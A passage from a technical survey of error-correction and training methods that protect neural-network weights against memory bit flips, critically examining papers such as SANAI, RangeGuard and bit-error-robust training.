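A carrier weight that hides one bit moves by at most one low-bit step, which is the reason given for calling the embedding invisible. A weight that hides five bits may have to move by up to 16 steps, and only three of its eight bits still describe its value. In MaxViT-T, an image classifier with 30 million weights, the parity takes up 37.5% of all stored bits, enough to fill five bits in practically every carrier. About 60% of the network's weights would then effectively be 3-bit, which would normally reduce accuracy noticeably.

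The reported accuracies show no such effect. ResNet-50 appears in six configurations with different codes and amounts of parity, and one hides more than twice as much parity as another. Accuracy without memory errors is exactly 82.83% in all six. Changing millions of weights in different ways would almost certainly change at least a few of the network's predictions. The figures are therefore most likely for the network before embedding, in which case they don't show how much hiding parity lowers accuracy.

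### When a codeword survives

A BCH codeword fails when it contains more than *t* errors, where *t* is the number the code can correct. If each of its *n* bits flips with probability *p*, the chance of failure is

P = Σ (from i = t + 1 to n) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*. The expected number of errors is *np*, so in a long codeword failures are rare as long as *p* is well below t/n. For *SANAI*'s main code, t/n is 12/127, or 9.4%.

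Tests on ResNet-50 support this rule. With a code that corrects four errors (t/n = 3.1%), accuracy fell to 2.6% at a BER of 6%. With one that corrects eight (6.3%), accuracy was 78.4% at a BER of 6% but 9.2% at 12%. The code that corrects 12 errors still gave 77.3% at a BER of 12%. A longer code that corrects 20 errors in 255 bits gave 75.7%, consistent with its lower t/n of 7.8%.

At a BER of 12%, *p* is above t/n, so the main code should usually fail. It doesn't, because the tests behind the main results place errors only in the protected layers. The parity bits in the carriers stay intact, which leaves 48 bits exposed instead of 127. For this situation the paper prints a failure probability of 1.3 × 10^-4 at a BER of 3% and 3.4 × 10^-6 at 6%. This can't be right, because failures can't become rarer as errors become more common. Recomputing the sum gives:

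| BER | Chance of failure, 48 bits exposed | Chance of failure, all 127 bits exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 × 10^-9 | 1.2 × 10^-4 |
| 6% | 3.4 × 10^-6 | 0.042 |
| 12% | 0.0035 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.15 | over 0.99 |

The printed value for 3% appears to come from the wrong column. The correct value favours the method, as long as the parity stays intact. If errors can also occur in the parity, about three-quarters of the codewords fail at a BER of 12%.

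### Results up to a BER of 12%

| Network and data | No errors | BER 6% | BER 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.09% | 94.54% | 93.06% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.93% | 94.51% | 93.70% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.86% | 61.96% | 53.22% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 76.14% | 75.95% | 75.70% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.83% | 82.41% | 80.88% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.59% | 85.28% | 77.89% |

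The researchers say that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of the original up to a bit error rate (BER) of 12%. Eight of the 13 image classifiers in their main results lose at most 1.3 points, but EfficientNet-B0 loses 9.6 and ViT-B/16 loses 7.7. The training method also matters. A ResNet-18 that had learned its INT8 scale factors during training fell to 27.4% accuracy at a BER of 12%, and still lost nine points after the researchers doubled the share of protected weights.

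Language models were tested only up to a bit error rate (BER) of 8%. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity barely rose, from 7.72 to 7.74, while Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 13.68 to 25.32. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at a BER of 6%. In the MMLU experiment, some of the parity bits had overflowed into the protected layers and were exposed to errors.

### Where the errors land

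In these tests, a BER of 12% means errors in 12% of the bits in the protected layers. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, those layers hold 19.3% of the weights, so the BER across the network is only about 2.3%. The researchers argue that voltage scaling and RowHammer cause localized errors. RowHammer does hit particular rows, but voltage scaling affects every cell on the lowered supply. A designer would have to run the carriers from a separate, safer supply to keep them free of errors.

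The layers that carry the check bits make up 60% to 80% of the network. A device with enough reliable memory to keep them free of errors wouldn't need the code. It could store the sensitive layers in that memory instead and put the check-bit layers, which tolerate errors best, in the unreliable memory.

The researchers also tested ResNet-18 with errors in the carriers at the same rate, which is a fairer test of undervolted memory. Accuracy was 93.9% at a BER of 6%. At a BER of 12%, it was 89.3% with each codeword's parity bits scattered across the carriers, 78.8% with the parity bits stored in sequence, and 10.8% without protection.

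But that figure is hard to reconcile with the survival rule. A codeword whose bits are all exposed to a 12% BER fails about 77% of the time, so most of the sensitive weights would get no correction. Scattering the parity shouldn't help either, since interleaving is no use against independent errors. The two layouts differ by more than ten percentage points, which suggests that the errors in this test weren't independent or didn't affect every bit of the codeword.

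### Unusually high ImageNet accuracies

*SANAI* reports 76.14% accuracy for an INT8 ResNet-18 on ImageNet, using pretrained weights from the TorchVision library. Guan and colleagues used the same library and measured 69.76% in floating point and 69.07% in INT8. *SANAI*'s INT8 figure is therefore 6.4 percentage points above their floating-point figure, and INT8 conversion doesn't normally improve accuracy that much.

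The paper doesn't specify which images were used, but its results suggest that accuracy was measured on 6,400 images rather than the 50,000 in ImageNet's standard validation set. All 42 ImageNet accuracies in the main results correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 6,400. Only 64% of two-decimal percentages do, so 42 in a row is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A random sample of 6,400 images would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the sample was probably easier than the full set. If the test software took the first 6,400 images in folder order, they would cover only 128 of the 1,000 classes, mostly birds, fish and reptiles. The drop in accuracy from one bit error rate to the next is still informative for those images, but the absolute accuracies aren't comparable with those in other work.

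### The comparison under burst errors

*SANAI* also compares the embedded codes under burst errors, which arrive in clusters, using the test procedure from the E3-CODE paper. The table gives accuracy at a BER of 6% for two ImageNet networks. The last column gives accuracy as a share of each network's error-free accuracy, averaged over eight combinations of network and dataset.

| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Average share kept |
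|---|---|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.01 |
| Opportunistic parity | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| Value-aware parity | 65.1% | 20.9% | 0.58 |
| E3-CODE | 70.0% | 36.9% | 0.72 |
| E3-CODE-H | 74.7% | 65.5% | 0.94 |
| *SANAI* | 80.5% | 77.8% | 0.97 |

The figures in the first five rows come from the E3-CODE paper and were measured on networks with lower error-free accuracy (76.1% for ResNet-50 and 71.5% for MobileNetV2). Two of *SANAI*'s developers also worked on E3-CODE, but they didn't run the older methods on the new networks, so only the last column allows a reasonable comparison. In that column, *SANAI*'s lead over E3-CODE-H, the stronger version of E3-CODE, comes mainly from the compact networks MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. E3-CODE-H keeps a slightly larger share in three of the eight combinations, including both ResNets on ImageNet.

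It is also doubtful whether *SANAI* went through the same test. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, *SANAI* reports accuracies of 75.5%, 75.1% and 73.3% under burst errors at BERs of 1.5%, 3% and 6%, while another of its tables lists 75.50%, 75.08% and 73.28% for random errors. The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 agree just as closely, up to a BER of 12%. Two different error patterns are unlikely to produce the same accuracy to a tenth of a point every time. *SANAI*'s lead of three percentage points over E3-CODE-H remains unproven until someone runs all six methods on the same networks with the same errors.

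### What the hardware does

The researchers also designed a circuit that checks weights on their way from memory to the accelerator. Its code differs from the one used for the accuracy results. Each block contains 16 weights, 14 of which hold a check bit in their lowest bit. The code covers the top seven bits of every weight and detects any combination of up to four flips among the block's 126 weight and check bits.

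The circuit adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and it doesn't delay the calculation. A conventional checker using the same code would need slightly less logic, but it would also need a separate memory for the check bits, 1.22 MB for ResNet-18. On an edge chip, avoiding that memory matters far more than the small amount of extra logic.

However, the circuit only detects errors and flags them for software to repair. The researchers rejected a correcting version because it would have needed a buffer as large as the entire weight file. It would also have miscorrected about 47% of blocks with three errors.

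This makes the circuit suited to rare soft errors, where an occasional flag can trigger a repair or a reload from flash. It would be of little use in heavily undervolted memory because the flag would be up all the time. At a BER of 1%, 72% of blocks contain at least one error, and at 12% practically all of them do. Software would then have to decode the protected layers whenever the device loads them and keep the corrected weights in more reliable memory. The researchers don't report how long this decoding takes on an edge processor, so the 0.41% overhead doesn't include the correction that their accuracy results depend on.

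### Narrower weights

Lower precision leaves less room for hidden check bits. *SANAI* estimates that going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights raises the parity from about 13% to about 70% of the network's bits, because more layers become sensitive, while the room in the carriers shrinks from about 62% to 18%. A ResNet-18 with 6-bit weights still reached 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bit error rate of 12%, with errors only in the protected layers. On ImageNet, the parity no longer fits even with 6-bit weights.

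In-place SEC-DED might work better for 4-bit weights, because it stores check bits in redundant high bits and doesn't change the low bits. A 64-bit block holds sixteen 4-bit weights, and only seven would have to lie between −4 and 3. But 4-bit formats have so few values that designers often scale the weights to fill the whole range, which leaves fewer weights with a redundant bit. Guan and colleagues left narrower formats to future work.

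## Protecting only the bits that matter

A few of the bits in a trained network cause most of the damage when they flip. A designer who knows which bits these are can add check bits for them alone. This saves the most storage when flips are common and the memory needs a strong code. At a bit error rate of 1%, a code has to correct dozens of errors in each long codeword, and check bits for every weight can add a fifth to the storage.

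### Learning which bits to protect

In *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020) fix the storage overhead and look for the set of protected bits that gives the highest accuracy. Their method allows wrong bits to remain after decoding, as long as the network still classifies well.

Each layer has a mask that marks the protected bit positions, and all weights in the layer share it. If the masks select k_pro of the network's k_total bits, and the code adds n − k check bits to every k data bits, the storage overhead is

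r = (k_pro / k_total) × (n − k) / k.

A network with 21 layers of 32-bit weights has 2^672 possible combinations of masks, far too many to try. Huang and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and adjusts them according to a score. Each round has four steps:

1. A small neural network, the actor, goes through the layers in order. Its input is the shape and size of the layer and the mask of the layer before, and its output is a mask.
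2. The software flips unprotected bits at random at the target BER and measures the accuracy.
3. The score is the change in accuracy minus a penalty for missing the target overhead. Going over the target costs much more than staying under it.
4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the score, and the actor shifts towards masks with higher predicted scores.

The tests used a bit error rate of 1% and a BCH code that corrects up to 115 errors in an 8,191-bit codeword. Protecting all 32 bits of every weight with this code would add 21.9% to the storage. The first experiment protected the same number of top bits in every layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Accuracy collapsed only when the storage overhead fell below 4.5%, or about 6.6 protected bits per weight. The learned masks lowered this threshold to 3.9%, or 5.7 bits.

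Most of the saving therefore comes from leaving the mantissa unprotected, which requires no learning. The learned masks reduce the remaining overhead by another 14.3%. Huang and colleagues report a 25.7% reduction for an ideal code, but a better code shouldn't change the percentage, because it lowers the overhead of both methods by the same factor. The two figures probably differ because separate searches produced different masks.

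### Why some high exponent bits need no protection

The learned masks often skipped the second and third exponent bits and protected lower ones instead. This is because in a weight such as 0.01, whose exponent field holds 120 (01111000), the second and third bits are already 1, so flipping either one only shrinks the weight.

| Exponent bit | Stored value | Weight after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 128 | 0 | 3.4 × 10^36 |
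| Counts 64 | 1 | 5.4 × 10^-22 |
| Counts 32 | 1 | 2.3 × 10^-12 |
| Counts 16 | 1 | 1.5 × 10^-7 |
| Counts 8 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| Counts 4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Counts 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Counts 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

The exponent bits worth 64 and 32 are 1 in every number with a magnitude from 2^-31 up to 2, a range that includes practically all weights. Flipping either bit shrinks the weight to almost nothing, which a network usually tolerates. The exponent bit worth 4 is often 0, and flipping it to 1 makes the weight 16 times as large.

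Huang and colleagues checked this by injecting errors in one direction at a time. Accuracy hardly changed when up to 1% of the stored 1s turned into 0s, but dropped sharply when 0s turned into 1s. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they flipped only the bits that the learned masks protected and a simple top-bits rule left out. Errors in the bits that only the top-bits rule protected had little effect.

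### What each protected bit is worth in an INT8 weight

For 8-bit weights, protecting the top bits worked about as well as the learned masks, and sometimes better. The code for these weights adds 20.7% to their storage if it covers every bit. The next table shows this code applied to the 1.73 MB MCUNet classifier with ordinary two's complement weights. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, in INT8 steps, caused by flips in the unprotected bits at a BER of 1%.

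| Top bits protected | Storage overhead | Extra storage | Remaining error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 45 KB | 7.4 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 89 KB | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 134 KB | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10.3% | 179 KB | 0.9 |
| 8 | 20.7% | 358 KB | close to 0 |

Each additional protected bit takes 45 KB of storage and halves the remaining error. Protecting four bits brings the error below one step and takes less storage than standard SEC-DED, which needs 216 KB. At this BER, SEC-DED leaves about half of all flips uncorrected, including those in sign bits, so the remaining error would still be about 10 steps. In heavily undervolted memory, protecting half the bits with a strong code therefore works much better than protecting all of them with a weak one.

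The drawback is that the decoder has to locate up to 110 errors in a codeword of about one kilobyte, and the device has to read the whole codeword before it can use any weight in it. An accelerator that streams in whole layers could work this way, but a microcontroller decoding in software would be slow.

### Counting the bits that can go unprotected

Mubarik and colleagues looked for a rule that chip designers could build into hardware for any network. They flipped the same bit position in every number of a chosen tensor, starting with the lowest bit, and measured how much the output degraded. They counted a bit as safe if flipping it raised a language model's perplexity by no more than 1%, or worsened accuracy or the speech recognition error rate by no more than one percentage point. For image generators, they stopped before the first bit that lowered the similarity to the error-free image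 by more than 5 decibels in a single step.

| Models | FP16 | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators (4) | 6–8 | 4–6 | 15–20 |
| Text generators (5) | 9–10 | 6–7 | 22–24 |
| Text classifier and speech recognizer | 9–12 | 6–8 | 24–25 |
| Vision transformers (2) | 11–14 | 8 | 24–27 |
| Convolutional image classifiers (3) | 10–11 | 7–8 | 23–24 |
| **Safe for all models tested** | **6** | **4** | **15** |
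| Mantissa bits in the format | 10 | 7 | 23 |

Some entries are larger than the number of mantissa bits, so those models apparently tolerated flips in the lowest exponent bits too. The image generators had the lowest entries in all three formats. A camera that only runs an image classifier could leave at least 10 of the 16 bits in each FP16 value unprotected, compared with 6 in a chip that must support every model.

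Using other datasets or injecting the errors elsewhere in the network moved a model's threshold by at most one bit. The damage can rise steeply just above the threshold. Flipping the second-lowest exponent bit in 1% of the FP16 values in Llama-3 8B raised perplexity from 6.64 to 7.01. Flipping the next higher bit instead raised it to 98.6.

### The three-tier code

The AMD design packs eight 16-bit or four 32-bit numbers into a 128-bit word and protects their bits at three levels. Sign and exponent bits get the strongest protection, the upper mantissa bits get single-error correction, and the lowest mantissa bits get no protection.

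The first two tiers share one set of check bits. In the usual version of SEC-DED, a single error makes an odd number of checks fail and a double error makes an even number fail, which is how the decoder tells them apart. The AMD code uses odd patterns for single errors in the sign and exponent bits, and even patterns for single errors in the upper mantissa. Two errors in sign or exponent bits also produce an even pattern, so the decoder may flip a correct mantissa bit and leave both serious errors in place.

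This compromise looks unnecessary with eight check bits, which provide 120 odd patterns for data bits. The thresholds require protecting only 96 bits per word in BF16, 80 in FP16 and 68 in FP32, so ordinary SEC-DED could cover all of these and still detect double errors. The even patterns save storage only in a chip that doesn't support BF16, where seven check bits are enough.

Mubarik and colleagues use "ECC savings" to mean the share of bits left unchecked, which they report as 37.5% to 62.5%, or 6 to 10 of the 16 bits in an FP16 number. The saving in storage is one check bit per 128-bit word. Each word has eight check bits, an overhead of 6.25%, and SEC-DED on all 128 bits would need nine.

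The encoder and decoder circuits are 27.8% smaller than those for uniform SEC-DED, but the design also splits the SRAM in two, which makes the SRAM about 4% larger. By the researchers' scaling to a 7-nanometre process, the split adds about 1,200 square micrometres to a 64 KB memory, while the smaller circuits save only about 50.

The main benefit is supposed to be energy. One part of the SRAM holds the less important bits and runs at 1.2 volts instead of 1.8. For BF16, it contains 40 of the 136 stored bits. Since switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, the expected saving is

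40/136 × (1 − (1.2/1.8)²) = 16%,

close to the reported 17% reduction in read energy. That figure doesn't include the circuits that convert signals between the two voltages. After subtracting them, Mubarik and colleagues give a net saving of 6.3 femtojoules per read. They also put the converters at 16 femtojoules, or 2.1% of the memory's read energy, which implies a total of about 760. A saving of 17% would then be about 130 femtojoules, and well over 100 should remain after subtracting the converters. If 6.3 is correct, the net saving is less than 1%.

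The accuracy results are more convincing. With a bit error rate of 10^-3 in the unprotected bits and 10^-7 in the protected ones, Llama-3 8B's perplexity was 5.362, compared with 5.366 without errors. The errors also had almost no effect on a second text generator, two image classifiers, a text classifier and a speech recognizer. An image generator's score fell from about 33 to 29.8 decibels, possibly because the BF16 hardware leaves five low-order bits unprotected, one more than is safe.

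This is indirect evidence about stored weights, because the design reduces protection only for values that the network computes during inference and keeps full protection for the weights. The thresholds also don't apply to INT8, which Mubarik and colleagues didn't test.

### RangeGuard: coding the range instead of the bits

Ko and colleagues correct only the errors that move a number far from its original value, whichever bits they affect. Their scheme, RangeGuard, divides the possible values into ranges and gives each range a short label. When the memory controller writes a 256-bit block, it determines the label of every number, computes 16 check bits from the labels and discards the labels. When it reads the block, it derives the labels again from the data and uses the check bits to correct any that have changed. If a label was wrong, the controller replaces the number with a representative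 value from the correct range.

This is their example for BF16 numbers, with the four labels written as two bits each:

| Magnitude | Label | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 00 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 01 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 11 | 8 |

A 256-bit block holds 16 BF16 numbers, or eight pairs. The two labels of each pair form a 4-bit symbol. RangeGuard uses a Reed–Solomon code, which corrects whole symbols however many of their bits are wrong. The code adds four check symbols (16 bits) to the eight data symbols and can correct any two wrong symbols among the twelve.

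In this invented block, errors affect the first three pairs:

| Pair | Original | Labels | As read | Labels as read | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, −1.2 | 00 00 | 1.0 × 10^38, −1.2 | 11 00 | 0.5, −1.2 |
| 2 | 2.5, 0.7 | 01 00 | 0.0004, 900 | 00 11 | 2, 0.5 |
| 3 | −5, 0.1 | 10 00 | −5.5, 0.1 | 10 00 | −5.5, 0.1 |
| 4 to 8 | all below 2 | 00 00 | unchanged | 00 00 | unchanged |

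In pair 1, the top exponent bit of 0.3 has flipped. In pair 2, a cluster of errors has scrambled both numbers. The decoder finds both wrong symbols and restores their labels, and the controller fills in the representatives. The mantissa error in pair 3 leaves the number in its range, so it uses none of the code's capacity.

RangeGuard can handle any combination of errors in two pairs, which contain 64 bits in total. SEC-DED with the same 16 check bits corrects one bit error. A second version of RangeGuard uses 8-bit symbols, which allow 16 ranges per BF16 number. The representatives are therefore closer to the original values, but this version can correct only one pair per block.

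Ko and colleagues tested both versions with single flips and with clusters of up to 32 bits, in weights and activations. ResNet-50 and the language model Llama-3.1-8B stayed near their error-free accuracy up to a BER of 10^-7, and Llama-3.2-1B stayed near its own up to 10^-6 and lost only a little at 10^-5. Without protection, the three models begin to fail at error rates 10 to 10,000 times lower. The version with closer representatives worked better for ResNet-50 and Llama-3.2-1B, and the one that corrects two pairs worked better for Llama-3.1-8B.

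The example ranges suit activations better than weights. Nearly all weights are below 2, so they have the same label, and a damaged weight of 0.01 would be restored as 0.5, fifty times too large. Setting it to zero would do less harm. The controller can hold several range tables, and a device would need a separate one for its weights. In tests, accuracy fell sharply when the ranges were much too wide or too narrow for the data. The table also uses only the exponent, so it doesn't detect flipped signs.

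RangeGuard could work well for INT8 weights, although the accuracy tests all used BF16. For bell-shaped data with standard deviation σ, Ko and colleagues calculate that the best four ranges have boundaries at −0.82σ, 0 and 0.82σ, with representatives at about ±0.38σ and ±1.27σ. If σ is 10 steps, the representatives round to −13, −4, 4 and 13. If the sign bit of 5 flips, the weight becomes −123 and its label changes. RangeGuard would replace it with 4, reducing the error from 128 steps to one. With two-bit labels, the code could repair one group of four neighbouring weights in every 32. The check bits would take 108 KB for the MCUNet classifier, half as much as standard SEC-DED would need.

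RangeGuard adds one clock cycle to each read. This slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008%, but GPUs can run other work while they wait for memory. A simple microcontroller would probably slow down more.

### The 32-bit numbers in an INT8 network

Most INT8 networks also contain some 32-bit numbers. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, flipped every bit of three small INT8 networks, one at a time. Almost all the flips were harmless, but in a few short stretches of memory, a single flip could reduce the network's accuracy to chance. These stretches held the biases and the parameters of batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range.

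A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum of products. Since the processor keeps this sum as a 32-bit number, the bias usually has 32 bits too. A flip in an INT8 weight changes the weight by at most 128 steps, but a flip in bit 30 of a bias shifts the sum, which was 410 in the earlier example, by about a billion. After the usual clamping, the neuron would then output 127 or −128 whatever its input. In a convolutional layer, the same bias applies at every position in the image, so a whole channel of the output would be stuck at its limit.

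Abumandour protects these parameters by storing three copies of each. At each inference, the program reads all three, uses the value that at least two of them share, and overwrites any copy that differs. He tested this with a thousand trials per network, flipping 32 random bits in these parameters each time, and counted how often accuracy fell by 10% or more.

| Network | Model size | 32-bit parameters | Overhead of two more copies | Failures with one copy | Failures with three copies |
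|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN (spoken keywords) | 56 KB | 2.3 KB | 8.2% | 100% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-8 (images) | 96 KB | 1.4 KB | 2.9% | 100% | 0.4% |
| AutoEncoder (machine noise) | 270 KB | 6.5 KB | 4.8% | 97.2% | 0% |
| MobileNetV1 (people in images) | 325 KB | 10.6 KB | 6.5% | 89.8% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 (images) | 7.3 MB | 41 KB | 1.1% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 26 MB | 111 KB | 0.9% | 52.8% | 0% |

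The extra copies increased running time by 0.3% on average and 1.4% at worst, on a simulated low-power processor.

The comparison slightly favours the copies because the test used 32 flips in both cases, whereas at a given BER three copies would have three times as many flips as one. With 96 flips instead of 32, about nine times as many pairs of flips could hit the same bit in two copies, so the failure rate for DS-CNN would be closer to 4%. That is still a large improvement for 4.6 KB of storage.

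Copying the 32-bit parameters leaves the INT8 weights unprotected. DS-CNN began to fail after about 40 random flips anywhere in the model, a BER of roughly 10^-4, while the larger networks mostly withstood 50 to 100. Copying may therefore be enough on its own where errors are rare. Where errors are more common, it complements other protection such as in-place SEC-DED, which depends on small INT8 weights and can't cover biases. Huang and colleagues leave biases out because, they argue, hardware can store them in other ways.

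Abumandour's method protects 32-bit floating-point weights without copies. The program stores the smallest and largest parameter values, and if a parameter falls outside this range, it resets that parameter's top exponent bit to 0. The share of parameters in which a single bit flip could reduce accuracy by 10% or more fell from 48.7% to 2.8% in ResNet-8 and from 52.0% to 7.9% in DS-CNN. The check added 2.5% to the running time on average.

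### When every weight has only one bit

Some compact networks use one-bit weights, each standing for plus or minus the same number. These weights have no low-order bits to leave unprotected, so a selective scheme must protect some whole weights and not others. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)*, did this for two small language models. They ranked the weights in each matrix by gradient, then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best solutions, to decide how many to protect in each.

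The device also has to know where the protected weights are. A map with one bit per weight would double the storage. Gao and colleagues avoid needing a map by reordering the network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, so they can move the neurons with the most important weights to the front and protect only the first rows or columns of each matrix.

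One of the models, BinaryBERT with 8-bit activations, is right about 91% of the time on a question-answering test with two possible answers. At a bit error rate of 10%, its accuracy was no better than guessing. Restoring the most important 5% of weights raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, and restoring 20% raised it by 37.

A practical version adds 384 check bits for every 256 protected weights, so protecting 5% of the weights takes 7.5% more storage. On BinaryBERT, this worked better than protecting all the weights with a Hamming code, which takes 75% more storage. But the Hamming code is a weak baseline because it corrects only one error in each 7-bit codeword, and at this bit error rate 15% of the codewords contain two or more.

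### How far a ranking can be trusted

A selective scheme works only if the importance ranking still holds when the device is in use. Rankings of bit positions are reliable because they mostly follow from the number format. Rankings of layers and individual weights are less reliable, and the best way to compute them differs between networks. *SANAI*, for example, ranks image classifiers' layers by measured accuracy loss but uses gradients when protecting language models against attacks.

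In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) estimated how much flipping the sign bit of each INT8 weight in nine image classifiers would increase the network's error. The most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 9% to 28% of the total estimated increase. Protecting only those weights would therefore not prevent most of the expected damage from random sign-bit flips.

Protecting only the most sensitive weights also did little to stop an attacker, who could move on to the next most sensitive ones. Rahaman and Bhunia had to protect 20% of a normally trained ResNet-18's weights to keep it accurate through 25 bit flips chosen by an attacker. Their strong BCH code added check bits equal to 18% of the weight bits, more than SEC-DED needs for the whole network.

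The choice of which weights to protect also depends on the data used to rank them. Rahaman and Bhunia ranked weights by their effect on all classes together. In two ImageNet classifiers, this ranking missed weights in the last layer that affect mainly one class. An attacker could flip bits in these weights to make the network confuse that class with another while overall accuracy stayed high. Ranking weights by the worst damage they do to any single class would catch them, but only for the kinds of damage the designer thinks to test.

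The type of fault can even change the ranking of bit positions. Mubarik and colleagues found that the number of safe bits in FP16 fell from 6 to as few as 4 when a fault flipped two or three neighbouring bits. Sign bits stuck at 0 in attention scores increased perplexity more than 1,500-fold, while sign bits stuck at 1 increased it by less than 10%, because most of those scores are negative or close to zero. The difference should be smaller for weights, which have both signs. For exponent bits, however, a mask designed for memory in which 1s turn into 0s could be a poor choice for memory in which 0s turn into 1s.

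A manufacturer can safely build protection for sign bits, high exponent bits and 32-bit biases into a device, because these will still matter after a model update. Masks for particular layers or weights need new measurements after every retraining. In Rahaman and Bhunia's experiments, ten epochs of fine-tuning with an added penalty on sensitive weights cut the number of weights above the original sensitivity threshold by a factor of 5 to 13. The check bits needed for the same protection fell from 18% to about 5% of the weight bits.

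## Training the network to tolerate errors

Rahaman and Bhunia's fine-tuning reduced the number of check bits a network needs. Some designers want to eliminate check bits by training a network that still works when thousands of its stored bits are wrong. The memory then needs no decoder, and the designer can lower its supply voltage to save energy.

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, make the most detailed case for training networks to tolerate bit errors. They argue that SEC-DED is inadequate for heavily undervolted SRAM, where words often contain two or more flips. Extra circuits can detect faulty cells or briefly raise the voltage, but they use energy or chip area. Training for error tolerance takes the manufacturer extra computing time once and adds no computation during inference.

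### Voltage, errors and energy

Their voltage figures come from an accelerator chip made in a 14-nanometre process. The average BER across 32 of the chip's 4 KB SRAM arrays rises exponentially as the supply voltage falls below V_min, the lowest voltage at which no cell failed. The energy per access comes from a circuit simulation of one such array at a constant clock speed.

Accepting a BER of 1% saves roughly 30% of the energy per access. Switching energy scales with the square of the voltage, so this suggests a voltage about 16% below V_min. The measurements on 28-nanometre SRAM cited earlier gave a much larger saving, 71.6% of dynamic power at the same BER. Part of the gap may come from a difference in baseline, because chips normally run above V_min for safety, and removing that margin alone saves energy without causing errors.

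The 30% also applies only to memory accesses. If the SRAM used half of a chip's energy, the whole chip would save 15%.

Small manufacturing differences determine which cells fail, so each chip has its own pattern of wrong bits. A cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at every lower voltage too, so the pattern grows as the voltage falls. Because the patterns differ from chip to chip, Stutz and colleagues treat them as random and give every stored bit the same chance of flipping.

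### Robust quantization

They ran most of their tests on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using a classifier with 5.5 million weights. Guessing would give a test error of 90%. They began with the conversion of weights into integers. The basic scheme turns a weight *w* into an *m*-bit integer *v* by dividing it by a step size Δ and dropping the fraction:

v = floor(w / Δ), with Δ = q_max / (2^(m − 1) − 1),

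where q_max is the largest weight the format can represent. Flipping the top bit moves the weight by about q_max. The next table shows the test error of 8-bit networks as they changed this scheme one step at a time.

| Scheme | No flips | BER 0.05% | BER 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| A separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
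| Range no longer centred on zero | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding instead of dropping the fraction | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

All five networks are about equally accurate without flips, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal their difference in error tolerance. Most of the gain comes from giving each layer its own range. With a single range, the layer with the largest weights sets q_max for every layer, and one flip in another layer can move a weight far outside that layer's normal range. INT8 networks with a scale factor for each tensor already avoid this.

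The gain from unsigned integers is harder to explain. Stutz and colleagues attribute it to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight once the range is off-centre. But their unsigned format is two's complement with the top bit inverted, apart from a shift of one step, so a random bit flip moves the weight just as far in either format. The improvement may come from how the software drops fractions, or from chance differences between training runs.

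Rounding matters most in narrow formats. In a 4-bit network whose weights were also limited in magnitude, rounding reduced the error from 90.4% to 7.7% at a bit error rate of 0.5%. Without bit flips, the difference was only half a percentage point.

### Why weight clipping spreads the load

The second measure is weight clipping. After every training step, the software sets any weight above a limit w_max to w_max and any weight below −w_max to −w_max.

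The usual training loss pushes a network toward confident answers, which need large sums in its last layer. Clipping helps because, when no single weight can be large, the network has to build those sums from many weights. Smaller weights alone don't make a network more robust. If all weights shrink by half, the integer scale shrinks with them, and a flipped bit does the same damage relative to the other weights.

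Suppose a neuron needs a weighted sum of 1 when all its inputs equal 1. Without clipping, it might have one weight of 0.5 and ten of 0.05. The largest weight sets the scale, so one sign-bit flip shifts the sum by about 0.5. If clipping limited each weight to 0.1, the neuron could use ten weights of 0.1, and a sign-bit flip would shift the sum by about 0.1.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Stutz and colleagues scaled an unclipped network's weights down to a clipped network's range, the error at a BER of 1% stayed at 35%, compared with 16% for the network clipped during training. They also trained clipped networks to be only 90% confident in the right answer, which removes much of the pressure to use many weights. The error at the same BER then rose from 13.1% to 29.4%.

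The limit has to suit the network. At a BER of 1%, the error was 13.1% with a limit of 0.15, 7.2% with 0.05, and 8.2% with 0.025. The tightest limit also raised the error without bit flips from 4.3% to 7.1%, because the network could no longer make high-confidence predictions.

The follow-up *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) set a separate weight limit for each layer. A single limit affects only the layers with the largest weights, usually the first and the last. Separate limits lowered the error both with and without bit flips.

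### Training with random bit errors

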